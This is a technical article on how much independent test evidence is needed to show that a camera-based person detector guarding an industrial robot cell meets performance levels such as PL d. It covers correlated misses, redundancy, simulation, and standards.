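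Assuming misses are independent underestimates the failure rate when a failure takes many misses in the same window, as it does under any lenient confirmation rule. The error grows with the length of the window because the formula multiplies by the miss rate again for every frame. When a single miss is enough to cause the failure, the assumption overestimates the rate, as it did for the faster walker with three detections required.

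Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, counted both ways on the same video. They placed simulated stationary robots on a one-metre grid in overhead recordings of pedestrians and checked 2.5 times a second whether a camera-based system would tell each robot to stop. In one scene, with their most accurate method for locating people and a 0.5 m limit, the system missed the danger in 56.7% of samples.

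In the study, an event is an unbroken series of dangerous samples for one person and one robot, and it counts as missed if the system never signals a stop during it. The system missed 806 of 1,778 events, or 45%. Events lasted 2.8 samples on average. If misses were independent, the system would have missed about 20% of events if they all had this length, or roughly 32% if their lengths followed a geometric distribution. The measured 45% suggests that a miss tends to persist to the next sample, 0.4 s later, which is as long as the slower walker's whole window.

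Their figures can't be used to estimate the miss rate of a safety-grade system. The detector had not been trained on views from above and found only 43% of the people in that scene, and some of the misses came from locating a person in the wrong place. The event count is also lenient, because a stop signalled in the last sample of an event counts as a success even if the robot would have had no time left to stop.

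## What evidence can support a per-hour figure?

The most direct evidence is a long record of approaches in which the robot always stopped. Suppose testers observe n independent approaches and the system misses nobody. If the true share of missed approaches were q, the probability of such a record would be (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this probability falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

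Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. To reach PL d, the example cell must miss fewer than one approach in ten million, so the test needs 30 million approaches without a miss. At ten approaches an hour, the test would take 3 million hours.

| Level | Limit per hour | Approaches without a miss | Hours in the example cell | Years of continuous operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 |
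| PL b | 10⁻⁵ | 3 million | 300,000 | 34 |
| PL c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 million | 1 million | 114 |
| PL d | 10⁻⁶ | 30 million | 3 million | 342 |
| PL e | 10⁻⁷ | 300 million | 30 million | 3,420 |

The number of hours needed depends only on the limit. A cell with one approach an hour would need 3 million approaches for PL d, and collecting them would still take 3 million hours.

These are minimum figures, and they leave none of the limit for hardware failures. A single missed approach raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the test for PL d would then need 47 million approaches. A good detector can also fail the test by chance. If its true rate were half the limit, it would miss 1.5 people on average in 30 million approaches and have only a 22% chance of missing none.

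*Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) calculates how much driving is needed to test car sensors such as lidar and radar. For a target of 10⁻⁷ safety-relevant errors per hour, it requires 19.2 million hours without an error, compared with 30 million by the rule of three. Its Bayesian method gives every possible error rate a starting probability, then updates these probabilities with the test results. The chosen starting probabilities favour low error rates, and ones that favoured no rate would give 30 million hours again. Berk, Kroll and colleagues write that even 19.2 million hours appears infeasible in most practical contexts.

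When a test has a significance level of 5%, more than 5% of the systems that pass it can still miss the target. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate systems meet the target, and the test passes half of those and 5% of the other 80. Ten systems that meet the target and four that don't will pass, so 29% of the approved systems miss the target.

### Frames, people and recordings

Thirty million frames are much easier to collect than 30 million approaches. A camera running at 25 frames a second, with somebody always in view, records them in two weeks. But they are worth far less, because frames from one recording resemble each other. If the misses in any two frames of a recording have the same correlation r, then m frames are worth

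m ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

independent frames. With r = 0.5, ten frames are worth 1.8 and a thousand are worth 2.0. However long the recording, its value never exceeds 1/r, or two frames. Thumm and colleagues allowed for the same problem by calculating an effective sample size, though in their formula the correlation can fade with time.

Approaches aren't always independent either. If the same 50 employees make all 30 million approaches, the test covers only 50 people's heights, clothes and ways of walking. If the detector finds all 50, the same formula gives an upper bound of 5.8% on the share of similar people it would persistently miss. This doesn't matter for a cell that only those 50 ever enter. For a product sold to other factories, it is better to count people than approaches, but recruiting 30 million people isn't feasible.

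Berk and colleagues handle successive errors in another way, by counting only runs of errors of at least a chosen length and applying the hourly target to those runs. Long runs are rare, so their counts in separate periods are roughly independent, even though the frames within a run are not. In the example cell, an engineer could count the runs of ten or more missed frames.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, measured how much the choice of unit matters. They trained groups of four networks to detect cars in lidar scans from KITTI and nuScenes, and used the networks' confidence and the disagreement between their boxes as two measures of uncertainty. They rejected detections above an uncertainty threshold, choosing each threshold so that wrong detections stayed below a set share of the accepted ones. They then tested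 whether the limit still held when they moved thresholds between near and far cars, between clear weather and rain, and between the two datasets, which had separately trained detectors. Each test could show that the limit held, show that it was exceeded, or be inconclusive.

They also calculated the minimum number of independent units needed to show that a limit α holds:

n ≥ ln δ ÷ ln(1 − α)

δ is the accepted probability of a wrong conclusion. For small values of α and δ = 0.05, this is the rule of three. With a limit of 1%, choosing a threshold takes at least 299 units without a wrong detection. Testing it takes 368 more, because Patel and Jung halve δ for that step.

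When Patel and Jung treated every frame as an independent unit, 168 of 240 tests were conclusive. But consecutive annotated nuScenes frames are half a second apart and show the same cars from almost the same position. When they counted each recording as one unit, only five of the 240 tests were conclusive, all at the loosest limit of 10% wrong detections. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, too few even to choose a threshold for the 1% limit, and the KITTI set has 45.

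The recordings can't support a stated 5% probability of error for the other 163 answers, though those answers aren't necessarily wrong. In a further run, Patel and Jung kept each recording together when dividing the data but still counted frames, and the thresholds that had consistently failed did so again. Even 150 may be too high a count, because some nuScenes recordings come from the same drive on the same day.

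The study limits only wrong detections, but this also affects how many objects are missed. In the frame-by-frame analysis, the thresholds that met the 1% limit under a new condition kept at most 29% of the correct detections. A robot cell using these thresholds would have few false alarms but would overlook most people. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target for missed objects, tested in the same way.

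### Test images that don't represent the site

A large number of independent images still proves little if they are the wrong images. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that image collections can't show that a model meets a safety target, however large they are. People assemble these collections from web searches and convenient recordings, so an image's chance of being included may be related to how easy it is for the model. The expected squared error of the measured accuracy is

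ρ² × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

where N is the number of images the model could ever receive, n the number tested, and σ² the variance of the model's accuracy from image to image, at most ¼. ρ is the correlation between being in the test set and being classified correctly, and ρ² stands for its expected square. A test set gives no way to measure ρ, and without knowing it, the upper limit on the error doesn't shrink as n grows. Goldman and Tsotsos calculate that with ρ = 0.1, testing half of all possible images is no better than testing 100 chosen at random.

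That example is extreme. By their own bound, ρ² can't exceed about n/N when the sample is a small fraction of the population, or 10⁻¹¹ for a billion images out of 10²⁰. Their mathematics shows that nobody can rule out a large error, but not that collected test sets usually have one. This still undermines a safety claim, which has to rule out large errors.

A representative sample is easier to collect for a fixed camera at a robot cell. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that some places produce their own random sample. For example, all the X-rays taken in one hospital over a year represent that hospital's X-rays, as long as they change little from year to year. An engineer who records every approach to one cell has a similar sample. It supports a claim about that cell, with its staff and lighting, but not about a cell in another factory.

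### What software engineers found earlier

Engineers met the same difficulty with ordinary software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, working at NASA, considered a system that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. They convert a failure probability per input, p, into one for t hours with K inputs an hour:

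P(failure within t hours) = 1 − (1 − p)^(K × t) ≈ K × t × p

At ten inputs a second, the probability of failure per input, p, has to be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. At that limit, the average time to a failure would be 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running 10,000 copies side by side would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

This formula counts every wrong output as a system failure, so if the inputs were camera frames, PL d would require a miss rate of about 10⁻¹¹ per frame. If each approach is one input instead, the formula gives the same conversion as in the example cell.

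Butler and Finelli's target is 10,000 times stricter than PL d, which falls in the range they call moderate reliability. Their argument therefore rules out direct testing on one robot cell, but not by a manufacturer with thousands.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the need for a long test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that the most frequent faults tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them brings smaller improvements. In one military-style command and control system, the total test time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures the ratio had risen to 70. Any fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way they see to gain confidence that it hasn't is a long run without failure.

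Engineers who retrain a detector on the people it missed are in the same cycle, and retraining can change its response to any image. Their one advantage is that they can store the recorded approaches and replay them through the new version in a fraction of the original time. But any recording they have used for training, or for choosing between versions, no longer counts as independent evidence.

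### Stress tests on difficult scenes

Testers can stage rare and difficult approaches. Suppose somebody crouches behind a trolley in one approach in 10,000. If testers stage 6,000 such approaches and the detector misses none, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for them is 5 × 10⁻⁴. These approaches then add at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ to the share of all approaches missed. At 10 approaches per hour, that is at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ misses per hour, half of what PL d allows. Waiting for 6,000 such approaches to happen naturally would take 6 million hours.

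The other half of the allowance has to cover the remaining 9,999 approaches in 10,000. Testing alone would take 60 million ordinary approaches to show that the detector misses fewer than one in 20 million of them. Stress tests therefore save time overall only if the engineer assumes that the detector practically never misses an ordinary approach, which means assuming that the list of difficult scenes is complete.

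The weights matter just as much. If people crouch behind trolleys in one approach in 1,000, the same 6,000 tests allow a contribution of 5 × 10⁻⁷, five times the whole PL d allowance. Berk and colleagues divide their 19.2 million hours by weather, with 65% in sunshine and 5% in snow, but note that these shares differ between regions. According to Goldman and Tsotsos, weighting by group also requires near-random selection within each group. A tester who always crouches in the same spot wouldn't meet this condition.

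Goldman and Tsotsos see a further problem with accelerated tests, in which engineers expose a product to increasing stress until it fails. Such tests are informative only if the engineers know why the product fails. Engineers often know why a worn bearing fails, but a detector can have many interacting causes of failure, and tests in good light don't show how it behaves in the dark.

### Simulation

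A simulator can produce approaches much faster than a factory. At one second per simulated approach, one computer would run 30 million in less than a year, and 100 computers would take three and a half days. Butler and Finelli show why this works for slow systems. If the real system receives one input a day and a test takes 0.1 s per input, testing to their 10⁻⁹ target takes 1.3 years instead of over a million years.

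The calculation assumes that the simulated approaches are independent and as varied as real ones, and that the detector misses simulated people as often as real people. Checking that the miss rates match requires real misses, which are rare in a good detector. Repeating the simulation with slightly different positions doesn't add enough variety if the same few digital figures appear every time. Thumm and colleagues ran billions of placements, but all the failures came from one person's recorded movements.

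Simulation is easier to justify for what happens after a miss, because braking and stopping follow known physics and engineers can measure a robot's stopping time directly. Czarnecki and Kuwajima used a simulator to find how many missed frames a car can tolerate. An engineer can then use recordings to measure how often long runs of misses occur, and use simulation only to decide which of those runs are dangerous.

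### Two sensors and their joint misses

Redundant sensors could reduce the required test time the most. Berk and colleagues consider three identical sensors that vote, so the system errs only when at least two sensors err in the same 0.05 s measurement cycle. If the sensors' errors are independent, each sensor can err once in 20 hours and the system still meets its target of 10⁻⁷ errors per hour, which takes only 40 hours of testing to show. If the sensors always err together, it takes the full 19.2 million hours.

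The test length depends heavily on how correlated the sensors' errors are. With a correlation of 10⁻⁴, where a second sensor errs in roughly one of every 10,000 cycles in which the first does, the test grows to 5,900 hours. The 40-hour figure also assumes that each error lasts one cycle. If errors lasted one second, independent errors would overlap more often, and by a rough calculation the test would take about 250 hours.

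Voting isn't necessary for a robot cell, where either of two cameras could stop the robot on its own. The system then misses a person only if both cameras do:

P(missed approach) = q × c

q is the share of approaches that the first camera misses, and c is the share of those that the second camera misses too. To show c by observation, testers need about 3/c approaches that the first camera missed and the second didn't. Collecting them takes 3/(q × c) approaches. For PL d, q × c has to be 10⁻⁷, so the answer is again 30 million. A second camera can make the cell much safer, but it shortens the test only if c comes from an assumption or a different kind of test.

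Hardware engineers routinely make such an assumption. For redundant parts in a Siemens design, Ding and colleagues use a conservative factor of 10% for faults that disable both channels. With c = 0.1, each camera could miss one approach in a million, and the test would take 3 million approaches, or 300,000 hours. But the 10% factor was not derived from detectors, and two cameras running the same network could easily have a c close to 1 for a person in an unusual posture.

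Software engineers have long debated whether separately written programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates they consider. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, still see clear evidence that using several versions together can bring some increase in reliability over using one.

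Testers can estimate c faster by staging scenes that the first camera misses and checking whether the second misses them too. Three hundred such scenes without a joint miss would put c below 1%. This assumes that the staged misses have the same causes as the natural ones, so the estimate would leave out any cause the testers hadn't thought of.

### Data from cells in use

A thousand identical cells running day and night accumulate 3 million operating hours in 125 days. But it is difficult to find out what the detector missed, because a miss that hurts no one usually leaves no trace.

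A second protective device can supply the missing record. In the cell that Ding and colleagues built for a humanoid robot, a light curtain (a row of light beams across the opening) guards the side where people can enter, and the robot has its own lidar-based obstacle stop as an extra. A manufacturer could run a new person detector in the same way, with the light curtain protecting people and recording every entry. Somebody would need to review footage only of the entries that the detector didn't report. This would put nobody in extra danger, and it would count approaches rather than frames.

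To add up hours from many cells, the engineer has to assume that they all run the same software and have similar people and scenes in view. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability varies considerably between users, and that a figure from one environment doesn't predict the figure in another. Adding up the hours also hides a single bad cell. If one cell in 1,000 has a blind corner and the rest are perfect, the average failure rate is a thousandth of the rate faced by workers at the cell with the blind corner.

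### What an assessor may accept

There is a strong case for letting a converted rate count as evidence when an assessor judges whether a machine's safety evidence is good enough. Littlewood and Strigini consider it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical targets where engineers treat other risks numerically. They add that the developer then has to demonstrate rigorously that the software meets those targets. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends testing software statistically, though another part of the standard states that very high reliability is hard to show this way.

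Road-vehicle standards also allow numerical targets. According to Patel and Jung, ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without any component failing, uses performance targets for parts of the system, which engineers can derive from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle. Under ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, training and test data that share near-identical frames are not independent. For machinery, IEC's specification for sensors that protect people goes furthest by setting permitted probabilities of error.

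Accepting such rates in principle doesn't make every conversion sound. Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving*, take a pedestrian detection system with an accuracy of 99.16% on 8,000 frames, or 267 s of video, and calculate

λ = −ln(0.9916) ÷ 267 s ≈ 0.114 per hour

The formula treats the 0.84% error as the probability of one failure during the whole 267 s video. If the accuracy is the share of frames judged correctly, the system made errors in about 67 frames, or about 900 an hour, roughly 8,000 times the published figure. With the same accuracy on a video twice as long, the formula would give half the failure rate. The calculated rate appears in a table beside accident rates for cyclists and pedestrians, where a reader could easily mistake it for a measured one.

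Pai avoids this problem by using the conversion only to set requirements. An assessor can accept such a requirement as a design target without accepting that frames are independent, but cannot accept it as evidence that the finished system is safe enough.

Ding and colleagues take the most cautious approach. They cite PFH_D values for certified hardware and leave the robot's lidar obstacle stop out of the safety argument, because nobody has established its performance level, self-checks or independence from other parts. They say a trained monitor that predicts whether a humanoid can stop safely gives "a probabilistic confidence rather than a certifiable guarantee".

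Under this approach, the manufacturer shows separately that the sensor can detect people. For a light curtain, testers use a test piece, such as a rod of a stated diameter. The beams are so close together that the rod, or any solid body part at least as thick, always interrupts at least one, so a few tests cover everybody. A trained detector has no such geometric guarantee, so it could find a test dummy in every position and still miss a man in grey overalls kneeling beside the robot. Careful development and testing may make such misses rarer, but they don't establish how often the remaining ones occur.

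Machinery standards leave room for different answers because they divide the work between them. ISO 10218, the industrial-robot standard revised in 2025, and a related specification cover ways of working beside people, while the control system is rated under ISO 13849-1 or IEC 62061, its counterpart for SILs. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in functional safety, offers guidance but sets no requirements. A later specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add them.

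None of these positions justifies rating a detector PL d just because its computer is rated PL d. A manufacturer can state the hardware's PFH_D and an upper bound on missed approaches per hour, along with the number of independent approaches and the sites that the bound is based on. The sum of the two rates determines the performance level. If the hardware has a PFH_D of 6 × 10⁻⁹ and the detector has found the person in all 600,000 approaches, the total in the example cell is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is PL a. If the risk assessment requires PL d, a light curtain or another certified device has to provide it, and the detector can be used in addition.
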